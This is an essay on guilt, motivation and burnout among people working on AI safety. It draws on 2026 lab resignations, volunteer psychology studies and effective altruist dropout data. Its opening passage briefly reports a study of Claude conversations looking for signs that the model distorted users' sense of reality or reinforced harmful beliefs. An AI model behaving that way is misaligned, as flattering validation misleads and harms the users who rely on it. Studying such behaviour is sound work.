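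Someone who takes heroic responsibility for AI might find it hard to understand why Sharma would leave safety research for poetry. One of his last projects examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, for signs that it was distorting people's view of reality or reinforcing harmful beliefs. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which could still be well over a thousand conversations in that sample, and users often rated the riskier conversations higher. This work was plainly useful, but Sharma did not present himself as the only person who could do it. His letter ends with a poem about following a thread through a changing world.

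Other people left AI companies that week for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Zoë Hitzig, for example, resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans. At about the same time, Hieu Pham, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that he finally felt the existential threat of AI, but he went on to ask what would be left for humans to do. That is a worry about people losing their purpose, which someone could have even if they expected everyone to survive.

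### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he said that the two companies were not acting responsibly and were more focused on beating each other. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his warning.

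A few days later he told the BBC that unless AI development slowed soon, there was "a strong chance" it would end humanity in the near future. He also said that the people still working at Anthropic were "genuinely frightened", The News International reported in *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

In these statements Coxon blames the companies. By saying "our lives" he counts himself among the people in danger, though he had also helped with the research. He seems to have felt answerable for two things he could control: whether he kept working there and whether the public heard what he thought. He could act on both in a week. Harry would ask what Coxon planned to do if the companies carried on anyway, but Coxon's reasons for resigning don't require him to have an answer.

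Outsiders can't easily judge whether Coxon's colleagues were as frightened as he said. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) offers some support, since its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". But the reporters admitted that such vague warnings are impossible to validate, and frightened employees may be more willing to talk to journalists. The reporters were also calmer about the danger than Coxon, writing that nobody was describing AI as an imminent threat of the highest order.

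Neither company immediately responded when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked for comment on Coxon. Another researcher, Bilal Chughtai, left Google DeepMind and said there might be little time left to stop AI from destroying humanity.

Sharma and Coxon publicly attributed their resignations to how people and companies behave. News reports have mentioned them alongside the staff on sick leave, which can make their resignations look like further cases of stress. But a healthy person can resign because he thinks his employer is doing wrong, and treating that decision as a symptom avoids answering his objection.

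### "Pacing the Frontier"

Before Coxon acted alone, many of his colleagues had tried to act together. On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,100 employees signed it. Fortune (2026) lists among them Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and senior scientists from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

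The request makes sense because no employee, and perhaps no company, can slow the technology alone. Suppose three companies would each slow down if the other two did. A company that slows down by itself falls behind while its rivals build the same systems anyway, so all three continue even though they would rather not. An engineer who resigns from one of them is in the same position, since somebody else will probably take her job. A government could make all three companies slow down together.

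The statement was also easy to agree with because it asked for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown. People who thought the danger was fairly small could sign it, as could people who shared Coxon's fears. This helps explain why so many people from rival companies signed, but it also makes the number of signatures a poor measure of how frightened they were.

A joint statement appeals to a person who feels responsible for everything because it gives her something definite to do and reminds her that over a thousand others share the problem. But de Hooge's experiments suggest that guilt can fade when others deal with the problem. An engineer might therefore sign, feel better, and think less about the model she is building, even though no government has yet acted.

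By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company had backed slowing development of the most powerful models. Babel pointed out that they had no concrete plan, no obvious way to reach an agreement without breaking competition law, and no clear way to check that everyone was keeping to it. Until they solved these problems, the employees who had asked to slow down had to keep working at the same pace.

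### Should stressed people leave the front lines?

The earlier LessWrong post *If you are too stressed walk away from the front lines* gives advice to people who cannot wait for the pace to change. It is mainly for readers who are cramming facts about AI because they are afraid, and it tells them to stop if stress is their reason for doing it. According to the post, such people can still be useful, but they should stay away from the work for which others are directly responsible. The author allows that this could be badly wrong, and that some readers might do best to put everything they have into research.

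Part of the argument is sensible. Someone who reads about AI until three in the morning because she can't bear not to is trying to relieve her anxiety, and she is unlikely to choose what to read based on what would help. People can also leave the front lines without abandoning the cause, as Dixon-Luinenburg did when she decided she would rather support a hero than be one.

But the post also says that the heroes who save the world will be alignment researchers, and readers disputed this. One defined a hero as someone who makes a sacrifice, or seriously risks one, to do what is right. By that definition, he argued, most new alignment researchers are not heroes, because they are joining a booming field, and if they belong to the effective altruist or rationalist community, the people around them will admire them for it. He thought the work could still be important. To feel less stressed, he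 advised, people should stop thinking of life as an epic drama and do what seems necessary.

The author answered with the example of the French Resistance, whose members risked their lives and their families' lives to blow up railways and smuggle Jews to safety. Many later insisted that they were not heroes and had only done what common sense required. This rather supports the critic, since it suggests that people can do dangerous and important work without seeing themselves as heroic.

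Another reader doubted that research would decide the outcome. He thought the people who save the world might be those who persuade companies to stop, or who write and enforce limits on the computing power used to train AI. If he is right, someone who leaves a lab to campaign for such limits has moved closer to the decisive work, and may find the new job at least as stressful.

The advice is also harder to apply to someone who already has an important job. A student who gives up reading about AI at night loses very little. If one of the institute's few specialists in biological risks leaves, her colleagues may need years to train a replacement. If the most worried people leave first, the institute could also end up with testers who are too relaxed. These risks are a good reason for an employer to keep her well enough to stay, but a much weaker reason for her to keep working while she is ill,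 because an exhausted tester misses things and a few months of sick leave may let her come back.

Employers may be paying less attention to staff stress than to recruitment. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* is an EA Forum post by someone who spent the summer of 2026 on a residency at Constellation, a workplace shared by many AI safety organisations. The resident had seen a fair amount of burnout there and heard similar concerns from others. The field uses student groups, fellowships and grants to bring people in. The resident had helped with some of this work but had begun to wonder whether anyone thinks as carefully about what happens to recruits next.

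## What keeps people committed for years

Charities have a similar worry about volunteers, who can leave whenever they like, and psychologists have studied for decades which ones stay. Some of the best-known studies are about people who helped AIDS patients in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when no treatment worked for long and most patients died. These volunteers chose distressing work they could not hope to finish, which makes them a useful comparison for people who work on existential risk.

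### Volunteers who stayed

In their 1995 paper "Sustained Helping Without Obligation", the psychologists Allen Omoto and Mark Snyder measured five motives among 116 AIDS volunteers and recorded how long each person kept volunteering over two and a half years. Two motives, humanitarian values and concern for the communities hit by AIDS, were mainly about other people. The other three were about the volunteers themselves, who might want to learn about the disease, develop as people or feel better about themselves.

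Volunteers with stronger self-regarding motives stayed longer. *Motive, Role Identity, and Prosocial Personality as Predictors of Volunteer Activity* (Finkelstein, Penner and Brannick, 2005) reports that concern for others was unrelated to length of service. A volunteer who comes partly to learn or to meet people can tell each week whether she is doing so, while one who comes only to relieve suffering keeps meeting more of it. Volunteers with less support from the people around them also stayed longer, perhaps because the work gave them company they lacked elsewhere.

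Cassel (1995), in *Altruism is only part of the story*, criticised this research because some volunteers reported their motives only after they had started, and by then they might have adjusted their reasons to fit their experience. Cassel also thought the questionnaire paid too little attention to how AIDS affected the volunteers themselves. A gay man whose friends were dying could be helping both them and himself, so it is hard to classify his motive as selfish or altruistic.

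Cassel's own data came from 587 volunteers at Gay Men's Health Crisis in New York between 1988 and 1991. Some, whom Cassel called "self-sacrificers", gave mostly altruistic reasons for volunteering, while "getters" mainly wanted experience and personal growth. These motives did not predict what the volunteers did. The self-sacrificers reported the least burnout, but also the least gratification and growth, and Cassel described them as emotionally disengaged from work they were still doing. Their low burnout may seem at odds with Tyler Alterman's collapse, but he gave up everything else for the work, and few of these volunteers did.

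Most volunteers gave a different pattern of reasons when asked again several months later, and as many had become less altruistic as had become more altruistic. Someone who joins an AI safety organisation out of guilt may likewise be staying for other reasons within a year.

Later attempts to repeat Omoto and Snyder's result have had conflicting results. Penner and Finkelstein (1998), in *Dispositional and Structural Determinants of Volunteerism*, followed volunteers at an AIDS organisation and found that altruistic motives predicted several kinds of volunteer activity. Finkelstein, Penner and Brannick then surveyed 302 hospice volunteers, expecting every motive to be associated with longer service, but found that none was.

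| What the hospice volunteers reported | Correlation with length of service | Correlation with time spent volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian values | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Wanting to reduce bad feelings | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Wanting to learn | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Wanting to help one's career | −0.20 | −0.26 |
| Seeing oneself as a hospice volunteer | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Believing that others expect one to continue | 0.26 | 0.33 |

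The second row is the closest any of these studies comes to testing guilt. *The Relationship Between Leadership Behaviors and Volunteer Commitment* gives guilt as an example of the feelings this motive covers. Volunteers who wanted relief from such feelings did not stay longer or leave sooner. But the scale also covers other troubles, so it could easily miss an effect of guilt alone.

The last two rows fit role identity theory, a sociological theory in which other people's expectations often get someone started. After enough shifts, a volunteer thinks of herself as a hospice volunteer, and she keeps going because that is what a hospice volunteer does. But the correlations are modest. Other people's expectations account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in length of service (0.26²). The identity could also be a result of long service rather than its cause. Only 29 per cent of the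 hospice's volunteers replied, and the survey left out everyone who had already quit.

Friends also mattered in riskier volunteering. In 1964, civil rights groups recruited students, most of them white northerners, to spend the summer registering Black voters in Mississippi, where opponents murdered three of the project's workers in its first days. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared 720 applicants who went with 239 who withdrew. Both groups had written about their reasons with similar conviction, but those who went had closer ties to other people who were going. About twenty years later, McAdam traced more than 300 of the applicants and found that those who had gone were more politically active than those who had withdrawn. The summer may have changed them, or they may have been more committed from the start in ways their applications did not show.

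When people in AI safety have friends and housemates who all work in the field, those ties may help them through a bad year but may also keep them in a job they ought to leave.

Altruistic motives look better in pooled research than they did in Omoto and Snyder's study. *Meta-analysis of volunteer motives using the volunteer functions inventory* (Zhou and Muscente, 2023) combined 61 studies with 38,327 participants and found that humanitarian values were by far the strongest predictor of outcomes such as satisfaction and the intention to continue. But people do not always do what they intend. Mark Davis and two colleagues followed new volunteers through their first year and found that satisfied volunteers gave more hours but were no more likely to stay.

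### From outside pressure to interest

Questionnaires about volunteering mostly ask what people hope to gain. Ryan and Deci's self-determination theory instead arranges motives on a scale by how far a person's reasons are her own. The example here is a researcher who has to read a 200-page safety report.

| Type of motivation | Her reason for reading the report |
|---|---|
| External | Her manager will be angry if she does not |
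| Introjected | She will feel guilty or worthless if she does not |
| Identified | She thinks that reading it could help prevent an accident |
| Integrated | That goal also fits with the rest of what she values |
| Intrinsic | She finds the subject fascinating |

A person with introjected motivation has taken on a demand without fully accepting it, and she enforces it on herself with guilt, shame or the promise of pride. This closely matches the motivation Soares wants people to give up. The motivation he would replace it with belongs mostly in the next two rows.

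People who believe they have an obligation can fall at different points on this scale. Ajeya Cotra, for example, endorses her duty to do good. Her motive is identified if she works because she agrees that the work matters, and introjected if she works to avoid hating herself. She could well have both motives on the same day, and a questionnaire would give her a score for each.

Many researchers have combined such scores into one number, often with weights like these:

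autonomy = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Suppose a researcher scores 3 for intrinsic motivation, 6 for identified, 5 for introjected and 2 for external. Her total is 6 + 6 − 5 − 4 = 3. A colleague who scores 5, 2, 1 and 4 has the same total, 10 + 2 − 1 − 8 = 3. The first believes strongly in the work and feels terrible when she stops, while the second enjoys the work and needs the salary. The total doesn't show this difference, so studies that report each type separately are more informative.

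In one of these studies, published in 2001, Luc Pelletier and three colleagues asked 369 young competitive swimmers why they trained, then checked who was still swimming 10 and 22 months later. Swimmers with more introjected motivation, such as guilt, were more likely to be still training at 10 months, but the difference was no longer significant at 22 months. Endorsing the goals of training and enjoying it each predicted persistence at both points. Swimmers who trained because of outside pressure were no more likely than others to be still training at 10 months, and were more likely to have quit by 22 months.

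Guilt may last longer in existential-risk work than in swimming, because a teenager can quit swimming without believing that anyone will die as a result. The study also did not randomly assign the swimmers' motives. But it followed them for nearly two years, while most experiments on guilt end within an hour.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Joshua Howard and colleagues combined 344 samples of students, more than 223,000 people. Identified motivation was particularly strongly linked to persistence. Introjected motivation was also linked to persistence, but also to anxiety and other signs of distress. External pressure was linked to lower wellbeing and not to persistence. These results suggest that Cotra could be right that guilt keeps people working, and Soares could also be right that it harms them. But most of the studies measured everything at about the same time, so some students may have come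 to value their courses because they were doing well.

Valuing a goal and enjoying the work also have different effects. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 124 workplace samples, Anja Van den Broeck and colleagues found that intrinsic motivation (enjoying the work) mattered most for employees' wellbeing. Identified motivation (valuing its goal) better predicted how well they did their jobs and whether they helped beyond their formal duties. In an earlier study of Canadian political campaigns, Gaëtan Losier and Richard Koestner found that people who followed politics because it mattered to them voted more reliably than those who followed it for pleasure.

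This makes sense, because voting is not much fun. An engineer who loves mathematics may drift towards the most elegant problems, while one who wants AI companies to use her test will also fill in the forms needed to get it approved. Soares's advice therefore has some support as a way to keep people doing dull but necessary work. There is less reason to expect it to make them happy, and somebody who values the outcome but dislikes the job may need to contribute to it in another way.

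### Harmonious and obsessive passion

Some people love and value their work and still suffer. The Canadian psychologist Robert Vallerand studies passion, which he defines as a strong inclination towards an activity that a person loves, values, spends a lot of time on and regards as part of who she is. In 2003 he and his colleagues distinguished two forms. With harmonious passion, the activity fits with the rest of her life, and she can stop when she chooses. With obsessive passion, she feels that the activity controls her, often because her self-esteem depends on it.

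Vallerand's two forms of passion are similar to the healthy and unhealthy kinds of impact obsession that Althaus and Tur described, but he and others have tested his distinction much more thoroughly. In 2015, Thomas Curran and colleagues combined 94 studies and found that harmonious passion was associated with positive emotions and other good outcomes, while obsessive passion was associated with both good and bad ones.

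Vallerand and three colleagues studied how passion for work relates to burnout among nurses, surveying 97 in France and then following 258 in Quebec for six months. Nurses with obsessive passion had more conflict between work and the rest of their lives, which predicted burnout. Nurses with harmonious passion had less conflict and were more satisfied at work. An obsessively passionate nurse might spend her daughter's birthday party thinking about the ward, which would spoil the party without helping her patients.

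The studies of people committed to causes are smaller. Ariane St-Louis and colleagues found that volunteers with obsessive passion neglected themselves more and were more likely to suffer physically for the cause, while those with harmonious passion got more satisfaction from it. Anne-Sophie Gousse-Lessard and colleagues found that among environmental activists, both kinds of passion were associated with mainstream activity, such as trying to persuade people, but only obsessive passion was associated with support for radical acts. Blanka Rip and colleagues reported a similar difference among supporters of independence for Quebec.

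Obsessive activists certainly do a lot for their cause, so a movement that counts only hours or petitions would have no reason to worry about them. The findings about radical acts are more troubling for heroic responsibility, because someone who feels controlled by a cause may find it especially hard to obey the moral limits that Yudkowsky adds to "whatever it takes". However, these studies measure willingness to commit radical acts more often than actual conduct, and people drawn to radical tactics may become obsessed because of the people they spend time with.

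### Moral exemplars

For their 1992 book "Some Do Care", the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 Americans with decades of moral commitment behind them. Scholars and religious leaders helped them draw up selection criteria, which included a sustained commitment to moral ideals and a willingness to risk one's own interests, and then nominated people who met those criteria. One interviewee was Suzie Valadez, who had spent years feeding families living around a rubbish dump in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico.

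Colby and Damon expected to hear about agonising choices and the courage it took to make them, but heard little about either. Most of the 23 people said they had simply done what they had to do. They were certain about their basic principles and generally cheerful, even after poverty or threats. Colby and Damon concluded that these people saw hardly any difference between their own interests and their moral goals, so helping others did not feel like a sacrifice.

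This evidence partly supports both sides of the argument about guilt. The exemplars felt that they had no choice, which sounds more like Cotra's sense of duty than Soares's advice to drop one's obligations. But they seldom spoke of driving themselves with guilt, and in terms of self-determination theory their motives look integrated. Not everyone who does such things is so serene. Irena Sendler's conscience still troubled her in old age.

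Most of Colby and Damon's exemplars were religious and said their faith supported their commitment, so they may be a poor guide to how secular people cope. The selection of exemplars also limits what the book can show about endurance, because a campaigner who was just as certain and cheerful but gave up after five years would not have met the criteria.

In a 2007 study, the psychologists Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer partly addressed this problem by adding a comparison group. They interviewed 50 Canadians who had received national awards, half for bravery and half for years of caring for others, and 50 similar people who had not. The award winners' life stories showed more personal ambition and more concern for others. These two motives often compete in everyday life, but for a person like Valadez, feeding more families satisfies both. This may help explain why self-regarding motives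 did so well among the AIDS volunteers, since a person who gets something she wants from helping does not have to choose between helping and looking after herself.

### Cultures of self-sacrifice and conditions at work

People who burn out sometimes blame their colleagues more than their own consciences. In 2019, Paul Gorski, Stacy Lopresti-Goodman and Dallas Rising published interviews with 17 American animal rights activists who had burned out. They sorted the causes into three groups: the activists' own motives and psychology, the culture of their organisations, and infighting and mistreatment within the movement.

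The first group would be familiar to many effective altruists. According to Faunalytics' *No One's Paying Me To Cry*, most of the activists said their dedication led them to overwork, and many felt they could never do enough. One compared the work to "shoveling the sidewalk during a blizzard".

But the activists also described what Gorski and his colleagues call a culture of martyrdom, in which people took pride in exhaustion. Organisations discouraged sick leave on the grounds that the animals had it worse. One interviewee's rule was "nobody's paying me to cry, so soldier on", quoted in *Study Shows Racism and Sexism Contribute to Animal Activist "Burnout"* (2019), an account of the research by the law firm Duane Morris. Eight of the 13 women attributed their burnout partly to sexism from men in the movement.

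An activist cannot remove that last cause by dropping the word "should". But the culture of martyrdom is partly connected to private guilt. A director who feels guilty about resting may praise staff who never rest, and a new recruit who felt fine about taking weekends off will soon learn not to. The researchers interviewed only people who had burned out, so they could not tell whether activists who stayed well worked in kinder organisations or put up with the same treatment.

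Burnout research has larger samples and emphasizes working conditions. A common model divides these into demands, such as deadlines and distressing material, and resources, such as help from colleagues and control over one's schedule. If two people who test AI models have equally tight deadlines, but only one may drop the least important tests, the other is more likely to burn out.

In 2017 Gunnar Aronsson and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of burnout and working conditions. Heavy demands, low control, poor rewards and insecure employment raised the risk of exhaustion, while support and fair treatment lowered it. The burnout researchers Christina Maslach and Michael Leiter give a similar list that also includes conflicts of values. A safety researcher may have such a conflict if her company keeps releasing models before she thinks they are ready.

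Trials with doctors suggest that improving working conditions can reduce burnout more than helping individuals cope. Maria Panagioti and colleagues (2017) pooled experiments on 1,550 doctors. Programmes for individuals, such as mindfulness courses, reduced burnout by 0.18 standard deviations on average, while changes to the organisation, such as lighter workloads or different shifts, reduced it by 0.45. Only a minority of the experiments changed the organisation, and less burnout does not always mean that fewer people leave. Even so, an AI safety organisation with exhausted staff should probably review its deadlines before recommending that they read "Replacing Guilt".

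Research on why volunteers leave has similar findings. *Predictors of turnover amongst volunteers* (Forner, Holtrop and colleagues, 2024) combined 117 studies of 55,335 volunteers. Turnover was lower among volunteers who felt that the organisation supported them (a correlation of −0.61), were satisfied with their job (−0.58) or had a good relationship with their leader (−0.55). Tilburg University's *New Approach to Volunteerism Needed to Counter Turnover* lists too much pressure, unclear communication and dissatisfaction with management among the common reasons for quitting.

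Some of these correlations may be so large because unhappy people give gloomy answers to every question, including those about their managers and whether they plan to stay. In *Exploring Volunteer Turnover Reasons, Intentions, and Behavior*, Holtrop, Soo and colleagues (2024) analysed comments that 252 emergency service volunteers and 2,235 Scouting volunteers in Australia gave in their own words. Their reasons for considering leaving included conflict with others, a poor fit with the role, feeling excluded, and having too much to do with too little help.

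Working conditions may matter more than motives, but the two affect each other. A researcher who thinks every hour of her work saves lives is less likely to refuse a second project or tell her manager that she needs help. Her manager may then conclude that the workload is reasonable.

### How many effective altruists drop out

If guilt wore people out quickly, effective altruism, which has so much of it, should lose members fast. In *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* (2018), Joey Savoie, co-founder of an organisation that starts charities, reported that about half of 38 effective altruists he knew had not kept up their commitment over five years. Most of those who drifted had once been very confident that they would not. No single cause stood out, though changes such as starting a job, moving to another city or having children mattered for many of them.

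A review in 2020 put his figures beside five other estimates.

| Group | People | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's contacts who gave up about half their income, or the equivalent | 16 | 5 years | 44% cut back |
| Savoie's contacts who gave up about 10%, or the equivalent | 22 | 5 years | 64% cut back |
| Early team at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 years | 18% dropped out |
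| Speakers at a 2014 retreat | 24 | 6 years | 4% dropped out |
| Others at the retreat | 45 | 6 years | 20% dropped out |
| People who made the career changes that 80,000 Hours valued most | about 27 | about 2 years | None dropped out |
| People who took a general survey of the movement in 2014 | about 1,500 | 4 years | 40% dropped out |
| Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income | Not given | 5 years | 23% dropped out |

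In Savoie's figures, the bigger givers cut back less often, and of the seven who did, only about two stopped altogether. This suggests that a heavy commitment need not lead to early burnout. But with groups this small, a gap of 20 percentage points could easily be chance, and people who give away half their income were probably more committed to begin with.

The other figures are also rough. If none of 27 people drop out in two years, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. The survey estimate is based on 885 people who said in 2018 that they had joined by 2014. Some of the missing people may have stayed in the movement but skipped the survey, and some of the 885 may never have taken the earlier one. Giving What We Can guessed in 2014 that about 5 per cent of its members dropped out each year, which comes to 23 per cent over five years (1 − 0.95⁵).

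The review gave most weight to evidence from the retreat and concluded that people with friends and colleagues in the movement seldom leave. It estimated that 10 per cent of the 500 or so most involved people would leave over five years, compared with 40 per cent of pledged donors with little other involvement. One reader pooled the figures and got an average of 23 per cent, with a wide 90 per cent interval of 5 to 41 per cent.

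All of this predates November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. The review had warned that its figures might be too low because the movement had not yet been through a major scandal. Giving What We Can reports that pledges grew about 40 per cent more slowly in 2023–2024 than in 2020–2022, partly because the wider movement was growing more slowly. That figure covers only new pledges, so it doesn't measure how many existing members stopped giving.

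These estimates don't show whether people were working out of guilt, care or interest. The low dropout rates among the most involved people are still some evidence that intense commitment doesn't usually collapse within a few years. But the reviewers counted anyone still taking part as involved, and people can take part for years while miserable, especially if their friends would notice them leaving.

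### Sixty hours or forty-five

Suppose a researcher works 48 weeks a year and can choose her weekly hours. If she works 60 hours a week, she has a 20 per cent chance of quitting at the end of each year. If she works 45, the chance is 8 per cent. These chances are invented for illustration.

At 60 hours a week she works 2,880 hours in the first year. She has an 80 per cent chance of still being there for the second and a 64 per cent chance of being there for the third, so over three years she can expect to work

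2,880 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) ≈ 7,000 hours.

At 45 hours a week she works 2,160 hours a year, and the same calculation gives

2,160 × (1 + 0.92 + 0.846) ≈ 6,000 hours.

| How long the work must last | Expected hours at 60 a week | Expected hours at 45 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,880 | 2,160 |
| 3 years | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| 6 years | 10,600 | 10,600 |
| 10 years | 12,900 | 15,300 |
| 20 years | 14,200 | 21,900 |

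The longer week produces more for the first five years, the two are about equal at six, and after that the shorter week is ahead. A researcher who expects AI to be powerful enough within three years to decide humanity's future therefore has a reason to work 60 hours a week, while a colleague who expects this to take ten years has a reason to work 45. They disagree only about when powerful AI will arrive, though each may think the other is reckless or complacent.

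The answer also depends on the chances of quitting, which nobody has measured for people in this field. A 20 per cent chance each year means about two-thirds quit within five years, which is higher than nearly every estimate of dropout among effective altruists. If working 60 hours a week raised the yearly chance only to 12 per cent, the longer week would still yield more expected hours over ten years, about 17,300.

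But the sixtieth hour of the week is probably worth less than the tenth. If each hour beyond 45 is worth half an ordinary one, the longer week's advantage over three years falls from about 1,050 hours to fewer than 200. The calculation also leaves out the effect of burnout on the researcher herself.

She may well not know when powerful AI will arrive. If she thinks three years and ten years are equally likely, she will get slightly more done on average with the shorter week, about 10,600 hours against 9,900. Choosing the longer week means about 2,400 fewer hours if the work lasts ten years, while choosing the shorter one means about 1,050 fewer if it lasts three. A shorter week is also easier to correct, because a rested researcher who learns that time is short can work longer hours the following week, but one who has burned out may need months to recover.
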